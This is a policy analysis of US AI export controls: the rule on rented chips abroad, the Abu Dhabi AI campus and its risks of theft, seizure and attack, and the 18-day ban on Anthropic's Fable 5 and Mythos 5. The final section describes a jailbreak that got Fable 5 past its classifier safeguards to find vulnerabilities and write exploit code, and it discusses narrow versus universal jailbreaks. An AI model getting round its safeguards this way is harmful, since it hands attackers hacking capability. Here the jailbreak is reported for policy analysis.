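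As in the 2023 control, BIS identifies restricted customers by where they and their ultimate parents are headquartered. The rule also covers some customers with no Chinese owner. According to Holland & Knight, a data centre's customer can trigger the requirement if it trains models for a company from a restricted country, takes part in that training or supplies models to such a company. Read literally, the last condition could apply to a Singaporean software firm that rents 800 H100s to serve its own model and has a Chinese company among its users.

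BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems" that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, presumably with shopping and video apps in mind. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The exception may not be secure, because the rule's introduction says that operators serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

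### What suppliers and operators must do

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking questions. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the checks that the foreign data centre has made on its customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

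A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that using them later for restricted customers above the threshold will require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement. US rules often disregard a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but BIS does not allow that exception for these chips.

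The licence requirement for a change of customers applies to a data-centre operator even if it did not help import the chips, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. An operator that was already providing restricted customers with more than the threshold before the rule took effect has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition such a licence would release the operator from.

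A separate licence requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries too high. American-owned companies are exempt. When BIS reviews applications, it considers each country's export controls and cooperation. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and the rule has a separate clause on the United Arab Emirates.

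### The threshold in chips

National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware as follows:

| Hardware | TPP per unit, approximately | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

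This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of frontier AI. It would take 758 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled weights. BIS has set the limit low enough to cover a company that trains a small model or serves a model to a moderate number of users.

Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator has 4,000 H100s and has been renting 1,000 of them to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company since early 2026. The computing power the tenant rents counts because its ultimate parent is in China. The total is 1,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. It could instead take back 243 chips, since the remaining 757 provide just under 12 million TPP. If it moved the tenant to B300s, it could rent out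 no more than 222 without a licence.

The operator must also consider the 2023 control, which BIS now interprets as covering data centres where a restricted company buys the chips or uses more than half of the total compute. This tenant uses a quarter. If it had rented 2,001 chips, more than half the total, BIS could have argued that the original shipment to Malaysia needed a licence. BIS says companies in that position "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", but Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first. Law firms describe the 50 per cent test as having no minimum size, so it could apply to a data centre with 100 chips.

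Any new chips will need a licence because the operator is in Malaysia and has no American parent. They will need one even if the operator drops its Chinese tenant and buys them for a local bank. The supplier will want to see the operator's customer records before applying for the licence. An American-owned competitor in Malaysia could import the same chips without a licence, but it would face the same limit on Chinese tenants.

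### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS can argue that it is still regulating chips, which remain subject to American law after export. Its regulations define a transfer within a country as a change of end use or end user, so renting chips to a new customer can count as a transfer even though no hardware moves. BIS has also long made licences depend on how a buyer intends to use a product.

BIS previously took the opposite view of computing services. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to chips through cloud services. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale thinks BIS supported it on the premise that it needed a change in the law, and doubts whether existing law authorises every part of the rule. BIS's support for the bill makes it harder for the agency to claim that the law was already clear, but does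 not prove that it lacks the power, since agencies also ask Congress to confirm disputed powers.

The licence for new shipments seems the easiest part to defend, because it applies when a supplier exports a controlled product. An operator's duties for chips it has already installed are further from ordinary export control. BIS's case is weakest where it applies the 50 per cent test back to 2023. It says that the older control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips sent to Chinese companies as recipients or users. But it had told the industry that renting out computing power was not an export, and six months before the new rule it told bona fide operators that they could carry on. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". Even if BIS never brings a case on this basis, the possibility gives it leverage over operators that want its approval for their next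 order.

### Whether BIS can enforce the rule abroad

BIS has few means of checking who is using a chip in Johor. It relies mainly on suppliers, which want to keep their access to American products, and on operators, which will want newer chips. The presumption of knowledge is well designed for this reliance because it gives suppliers a commercial reason to demand information that BIS could not easily get itself. But it does little against an operator that wants no more chips and ignores the 90-day deadline.

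Customer checks also have limits. An operator can verify who signed the contract and, with more work, who owns that company, but it is less likely to know whether the customer resells capacity or trains a model for someone else. Megaspeed is a discouraging precedent. Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there, but legislators were still asking what checks it had done, and counting chips does not reveal who is using them over a network.

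Splitting work across data centres to stay below the threshold is probably a smaller problem. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents. To keep all of these chips below the threshold, the companies would need to spread them across more than 1,300 data centres with no links between them. They could still run finished models that way, though somewhat less efficiently, but large training runs require closely connected chips.

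Host governments could find out much more than BIS can. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The government could then question an operator that declares 1,000 chips but draws enough power for 3,000. Commerce has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. These threats may secure cooperation from governments that depend on American trade, but they escalate a dispute with a data-centre company into one with its host government.

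There is also a case for the United States to prefer rental to sale. If relations worsen, an operator can cut off a Chinese tenant, which is left with no chips, but nobody can recall chips already delivered. However, rental gave Chinese developers access to newer chips than they could legally buy, and Washington often did not know who was using them. The new rule allows a compromise in which BIS licenses particular tenants and learns who they are. How much rental continues will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

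### The cost to partner countries

Companies in the five named countries bear most of the burden. Their governments are not under a US arms embargo, and many of their data centres have no Chinese customers, but local operators must now wait for a licence for every advanced chip they buy. Because American-owned companies are exempt, a bank in Jakarta that needs computing power quickly has a reason to choose an American cloud provider over an Indonesian one. BIS can defend the exemption by arguing that it has more authority over American companies, but those companies still gain a commercial advantage. This gives the five governments another reason to want computing power that does not depend on Washington.

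Operators elsewhere can still import chips for ordinary customers, but they and the banks that finance them have to examine tenants more closely. Katten advises operators to sign contracts that ban restricted use and resale and let them audit and suspend customers, and lenders to add export-control checks to their loans.

The rule also affects chip designers, because BIS tightened its requirements for the factories that make their chips to stop Chinese firms from having advanced chips made abroad. Holland & Knight notes that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new terms, and expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved.

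These companies and governments have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, and BIS can amend it in response. On 3 December, Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the rule with the original threshold and the same five countries.

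## Hosting American AI abroad: Abu Dhabi and other sites

The largest planned site for American AI outside the United States is a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus near Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. The two countries' presidents attended its unveiling in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The same week, BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much of their computing power American companies could place in the Emirates.

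Stargate UAE is the 1 GW first phase of the campus, though people often confuse it with the whole campus (The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Its estimated cost has risen by half since the spring of 2025, according to Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026).

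A current Nvidia chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The first 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips, and the full 5-gigawatt campus about 2.5 million. If all of them were B200s, the first 100,000 would have the computing power of about 227,000 H100s, and the full campus that of about 5.7 million, a third of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world's present AI compute.

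### Who owns what

The campus is under Emirati jurisdiction, regardless of who owns the land. Khazna Data Centers, an affiliate of G42, is constructing the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. An American partner in a dispute with its landlord is therefore also in a dispute with a senior member of the government.

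Under the plan announced in 2025, OpenAI and Oracle operate the first phase. US rules allow either G42 or an approved American company to receive the chips. OpenAI continues to own its models.

Press reports in May 2025 described a draft agreement under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. G42's 100,000 chips a year would have been twice the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for the whole country, although that cap did not apply to approved operators. Actual permissions began much lower. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

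Much of the capacity is presumably for users outside the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first phase alone could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the campus could serve roughly half the world's population.

In return, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters. The White House said in 2025 that the American sites the Emirates financed would be at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The Emirates have also pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years for energy and manufacturing as well as AI, as the ambassador explains in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). This amounts to $140 billion a year, about a quarter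 of the country's annual output, so it is safer to read the pledge as an ambition than as a budget.

### What has been built

Construction began in 2025, and Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that the first chips had arrived. By August Khazna had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and was installing equipment in them. One of its executives told Khaleej Times that the company would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the 200 MW as almost finished.

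Most of the encouraging reports come from companies and officials with a stake in the project. In late October, The National still expected the first 200 MW in 2026, but said that progress on the first phase was unclear and that everything beyond that phase existed only on paper. The nearly complete 200 MW is 4 per cent of the planned campus.

### Which licences apply

Advanced chips bound for the United Arab Emirates need a US licence unless the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the list in July 2026 through a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which also moved the country from Country Group D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners. BIS was no longer enforcing chip licence requirements for most countries outside Group D, so the move alone would have let Emirati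 buyers import chips freely. BIS therefore added a separate clause to keep the licence requirement.

The approved list covers all Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry, but not state-owned companies. It also includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list and would have to apply. The Commerce Secretary decides on each application within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

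G42 and its cloud company Core42 are on the list only until 6 April 2027, and must apply again unless they have become American companies by then. If BIS applied its usual headquarters test, G42 might count as American by moving its headquarters to the United States, even if Sheikh Tahnoun still controlled it.

The November 2026 rule restates the requirement for the Emirates but, according to Holland & Knight, exempts transactions that involve only preapproved entities. This exception appears to carry over the July list. It is narrower than the one for Malaysia or Brazil, where American ownership is enough, because even American companies qualify only if BIS has named them.

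Companies on the list must still follow controls on how they use the chips. G42, or Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, would need a licence to rent Chinese customers more than the 12 million TPP that the November rule allows.

### Theft of the weights

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that an intruder in an AI data centre could steal finished model weights, training data or proprietary software, or secretly manipulate a model.

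The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources assumed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
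| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable agencies | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The lower levels require good ordinary security. The higher levels require a developer to keep fewer copies of the weights, limit even its own staff's access, keep the weights encrypted while the chips use them, and eventually isolate the machines from outside networks. RAND thought reaching SL5 would take years and require government help.

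Developers have since used the scale in their own policies. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended RAND levels for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities. Anthropic first applied its own stricter standard, ASL-3, in May 2025, but the standard does not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company.

State intelligence services are the attackers that matter most in Abu Dhabi. Chinese intelligence would probably treat the weights of a leading American model as a top priority wherever they were, so a site in Texas would need the same protection from hackers. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati services could also gain physical access by placing people among the staff or contractors, or by inspecting the building under local law. A site exposed to an agency with that kind of access should meet at least RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4). A developer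 that cannot reach SL4 there can still keep its newest weights in the United States and run older models at the site.

The United Arab Emirates accepted the general aim of preventing theft when it joined Australia, Britain, Japan and others in signing a US-sponsored declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, The National reported. Only a site inspection could settle whether a particular building can keep out a foreign agency.

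### Seizure and pressure from the host

If the Emirati government seized the site, it would gain the chips but lose access to newer ones. It would also risk its investments in the United States and its relations with the US government, whose troops use Al Dhafra Air Base, near the campus. Seizure seems unlikely while the two governments remain partners.

Less visible pressure is more plausible. State-backed bodies plan the UAE's power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together, so the government could delay a grid connection or ask for better terms without breaking a contract. It could also order an operator to disclose data or change how it runs the site, which Brookings describes as a risk even in allied countries. In Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), the government's head of cyber security says data centres must be secured "as sovereign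 assets" and that protection must reach every vendor with remote access. This is sensible policy for a host, but it would also apply to American operators, which are among those vendors.

The power this gives the Emirates depends on how much of the campus they finish. The first 200 MW would be little more than 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI could replace it elsewhere at some cost, but five gigawatts would be much harder to replace. Brookings draws a cautious comparison with Taiwan, whose chip factories the rest of the world could not quickly replace, and suggests that concentrating training sites abroad could lead the United States to make new commitments to defend them.

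### Military attack

After the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon Web Services sites in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In September Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services there were still disrupted. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map.

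Six people told Reuters that the Emirates are revising the plan. The first phase stays near Al Dhafra with added protection, while later phases would probably move to smaller sites around the country. Officials are considering underground halls, mountain sites for military data, missile and drone interceptors, and duplicate power and cooling. G42 says work is progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the project's details.

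Spreading data centres across more sites limits what one strike can destroy, but each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. Brookings doubts that hardening a site can reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect the site's power supply. Theft of model weights would do more harm to the American lead in AI than the destruction of a data centre, which is a great loss to its owners and customers but does not give Iran a working model.

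### Diversion to China

Washington worried about diversion through the Emirates well before the campus. G42 used to work with Huawei but agreed to use American technology instead when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, as Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* reports. The Emirates is also a major trading hub, where goods in transit attract little notice. BIS has an export control officer there and says it works closely with the authorities.

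Chips would probably be hard to steal from a large campus, because its owners know how many they bought and inspectors can count them in one location. Brookings points out that single H100s are portable enough to smuggle, but a missing rack would be hard to overlook. Renting computing power to a Chinese company through an intermediary would be easier to hide than theft.

The exemption for government agencies could be a weaker point. Emirati ministries can import advanced chips without a licence or a fixed limit, and BIS is less likely to get a thorough inspection of a defence ministry's data centre than of Microsoft's. The exemption makes sense only if Washington trusts the Emirati government itself. BIS defends this trust by citing the UAE's export controls and its role in the war with Iran.

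### American leverage over the Emirates

The United States has considerable power over the United Arab Emirates as a host. It could let G42's approval lapse in April 2027, remove companies from the list or slow the supply of newer chips. It also keeps some control over chips already in the country under the November rule.

The Emirates also depend on American AI services. In November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI's software to plan production and manage its business, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ADNOC could lose access to that software even if every server it used were in Abu Dhabi. States that build for their own use are trying to escape this dependence. Al Otaiba has ruled that out for the Emirates, saying "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away."

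Each side could therefore hurt the other, which probably makes the deal more stable. At present the Emirates need American chips and models far more than American companies need the campus, but the companies would have much more to lose with several gigawatts in operation.

### The case for building abroad

Electricity is the strongest commercial reason to build in the Emirates, but the country does not have 5 GW to spare. It used about 173 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, including 3 TWh in data centres. At full load, 1 GW of data centres uses 8.8 TWh a year, so 5 GW would use nearly 44 TWh, about a quarter of the country's 2025 consumption.

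The UAE's advantage is how quickly it can build new power supply. One project due in 2027 combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with large batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock, at a cost of $6.1 billion. Another is a 1 GW gas plant dedicated to data centres. In the United States, projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 GW are waiting for a grid connection, and some localities have stopped approving data centres. American companies can still build at home, however. Brookings notes that the United States connects new sites faster than almost any other country, and that developers can avoid the queue by building generators on site.

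Emirati money is useful because frontier developers rely heavily on private capital. The Emirati commitment to finance American sites as well partly answers the objection that the campus moves investment abroad. But the case for Emirati money does not depend on where the servers are, because a sovereign wealth fund can invest in Texas without a campus in Abu Dhabi.

Supporters also argue that hosting keeps partners from adopting Chinese technology. Huawei produces few AI chips, so the greater risk for now is that partners will adopt Chinese open-weight models. A country whose companies and ministries already use OpenAI's models has less reason to switch.

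Together, these reasons justify hosting substantial American computing power in Abu Dhabi. They are much weaker reasons for putting the newest models there, or for building so much capacity there that American developers could not manage without it.

### Training sites and inference sites

Whether a foreign site is acceptable depends largely on the work done there. Brookings argues that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions.

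Inference benefits most from foreign sites because being close to users reduces delays and network costs. If one site is lost, the service can continue from other sites that hold the same model, but each extra copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft.

Training can be done wherever there is electric power, but it is the more sensitive work. A training site may hold unreleased models, the code and data behind them, and records of failed experiments that would save a rival time. A damaged or seized training cluster also takes longer to replace, because its chips must be close together. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in Abilene, Texas, according to UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*.

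The distinction between training and inference is hard to enforce by inspecting hardware, because the same chips do both. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, with 227,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of peak speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlled weights, in about 13 days if its two buildings were linked well enough. Some inference is also as sensitive as training, because researchers run models to test ideas and produce training data. Brookings counts such work as frontier development.

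If the Emirates split up the campus, the distinction between training and inference may matter less there, because smaller sites far apart work well for inference but are poorly suited to large training runs. In that case, Iranian drones would have done more than any US rule to keep frontier training out of the country.

### Norway and Australia

Norway offers some of the same attractions with fewer political risks. In July 2025 OpenAI, the British cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced Stargate Norway, a site near Narvik. Its first stage is planned to use 230 MW of hydropower, slightly more than the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. Norway was one of the 18 allies in the Diffusion Rule's favoured group, and as a NATO member it has a treaty commitment from the United States to help defend it, which the Emirates lack. But it cannot offer the Emirates' combination of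 a single 5 GW plan and state funds willing to match the spending in America.

Anthropic is considering a handful of foreign countries, including Australia, as a second location for training models, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, which compiled its account from other press reports. Australia is far from most of Anthropic's users, which would be a drawback for inference but hardly matters for training. Training is also more sensitive than inference, and Australia is a US treaty ally and a member of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A developer there would still be under foreign law, but Washington already shares many of its secrets with Australia.

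David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation that works on AI security, wants the United States to spread its risks by building in other trusted countries, and thinks it is very much in Australia's interest to be one of them. One obstacle is copyright, because it remains unsettled what material Anthropic could train its models on there and what it would owe the owners.

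## The 18-day export ban on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), this was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

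The order applied to access that a developer sells over a network, not to chips or data centres. Customers lost the models wherever the servers were.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

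Commerce issued the order three days after Mythos 5 launched. HSF Kramer and the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) both wrongly date Mythos 5 to April, which makes the order look like a reaction to a two-month-old model. The model that alarmed security experts in April was Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic also reserved for Glasswing partners.

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers. When they block a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would probably still reach nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute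 and several private organisations helped test these safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### The order of 12 June

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies some of its compute. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

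David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He says Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, and the government then acted "reluctantly" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic's statement that evening does not mention such a request.

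The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or to release it to a foreign person, even one in the United States, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. A foreign person was anyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, which included some of Anthropic's engineers.

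Because of this definition, a ban on foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown. A web service can imperfectly block whole countries using internet addresses and billing details, but these do not show whether a customer in Chicago has a green card. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it removed both models within hours. Its other models stayed online.

### The evidence and Anthropic's reply

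Lutnick said he feared that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details, and said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

The next day Semafor reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that the White House had acted partly because it also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos 5. If the report is true, this problem was quite different from the jailbreak. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so intruders would have needed a partner's account or inside help. A nationality rule adds little protection against people who already lie about who they are, although a complete shutdown does stop them.

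Anthropic later tested other models on the Amazon findings and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. On this evidence, a Chinese intelligence officer could have done the work in the report without Fable 5. Anthropic ran these tests during a dispute about its own product, so the results deserve some caution. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed the report, told the Washington Examiner that the output could help users find vulnerabilities and write test scripts, which someone could then develop into proof-of-concept code.

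Officials may have worried less about these particular vulnerabilities than about what other capabilities a jailbreak could unlock. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and researchers had got past some of them within days. Someone else might get further and gain access to what Anthropic calls the best hacking model available.

Anthropic replied that most jailbreaks are narrow and unblock one specific behaviour, whereas a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about how much can be inferred from a narrow jailbreak about the chance of a universal one. Thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak seem to be better evidence about that chance than one narrow jailbreak, but they cannot rule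 out a universal one.

### From shutdown to restoration

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials in Washington the next day. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had judged other models by the same standard and what would persuade him to restore access.

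On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had the stronger safeguards. Officials may have trusted a vetted list of users more than the classifiers.

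Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also refuses more harmless requests during routine programming. The company promised to give the government more early access to future models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It described these as a mix of existing cooperation and new proposals.

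According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own AI testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is fair, it is awkward for Commerce, because the ban was based on the supposed weakness of the old safeguards.

### The powers Commerce used

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, the instrument with which BIS has stopped particular chip sales. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, says the letter relied on two provisions:

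- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control specialist told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries.

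Section 744.22 does not fit the order well. It covers certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's letter applied equally to Canadians and Japanese. Is-informed letters usually deal with specific counterparties, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, and this one was unprecedented in its breadth. Commerce could answer that an online service has no fixed destination, since a Chinese officer can open an account by posing as a Canadian. That is a real difficulty, but the order did not address it fully, because the officer could also pose as an American and Americans needed no licence.

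The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, they said, section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told another House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer explains why the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter, but if the members read the law correctly, it does not explain why Commerce could skip the section 4817 process.

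### Whether serving a model is an export

If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question and reads the answer, Commerce has to show that Anthropic exported something to her before it can require a licence. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written for the legal publication Lawfare before Lutnick's letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) considers whether the export could be the model's weights, its answers or access to the running model.

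The weights are the easiest to bring under export law, but they stay on the servers. A control on them would cover foreign engineers who work with them directly and, presumably, copies that a developer sends to data centres abroad. It would not cover the lawyer in Toronto. The Diffusion Rule's licence for weights worked this way and left foreign customers free to use models over a network. Lutnick did not rely on that licence, which BIS had promised not to enforce.

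An answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory matches the danger that officials described, but it supports control over only certain answers, and most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign use would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter controls the models and does not mention individual answers or specify which controlled items those answers might help to build.

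The order restricted access, but BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on its website. The deemed-export rule requires a release of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code.

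The House also seems to have thought that BIS needed a new law for this, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The November rule on rented chips faces the same objection, but BIS can at least point to hardware that has left the United States. When a foreign customer uses a model on an American server, only the model's output leaves the country.

Commerce's best reply is probably that enough access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because of distillation, the training of a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities by querying them systematically. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. Engineers can sometimes do this with great effort, yet the rules do not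 treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Anthropic says rivals already use distillation. The bigger problem for Commerce is that distillation requires an enormous number of queries. The risk of distillation could justify limits on heavy automated use, but it hardly explains a ban that covers the lawyer in Toronto.

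Commerce therefore has a good claim to control weights, an arguable claim to control particular answers, and a poor claim to control ordinary use. Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services to Russia, but the statute exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

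### The "kill switch" critique

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the effect of the order a "global kill switch". He accepts that the legal framework is "facially plausible" but objects that the government acted without any stated standard, on contested technical facts, against a company it was already fighting. He wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off. Days before the order, Amodei had asked for a government power to block dangerous releases, with protection against political favouritism, so Anthropic too objected to the process rather than the power itself.

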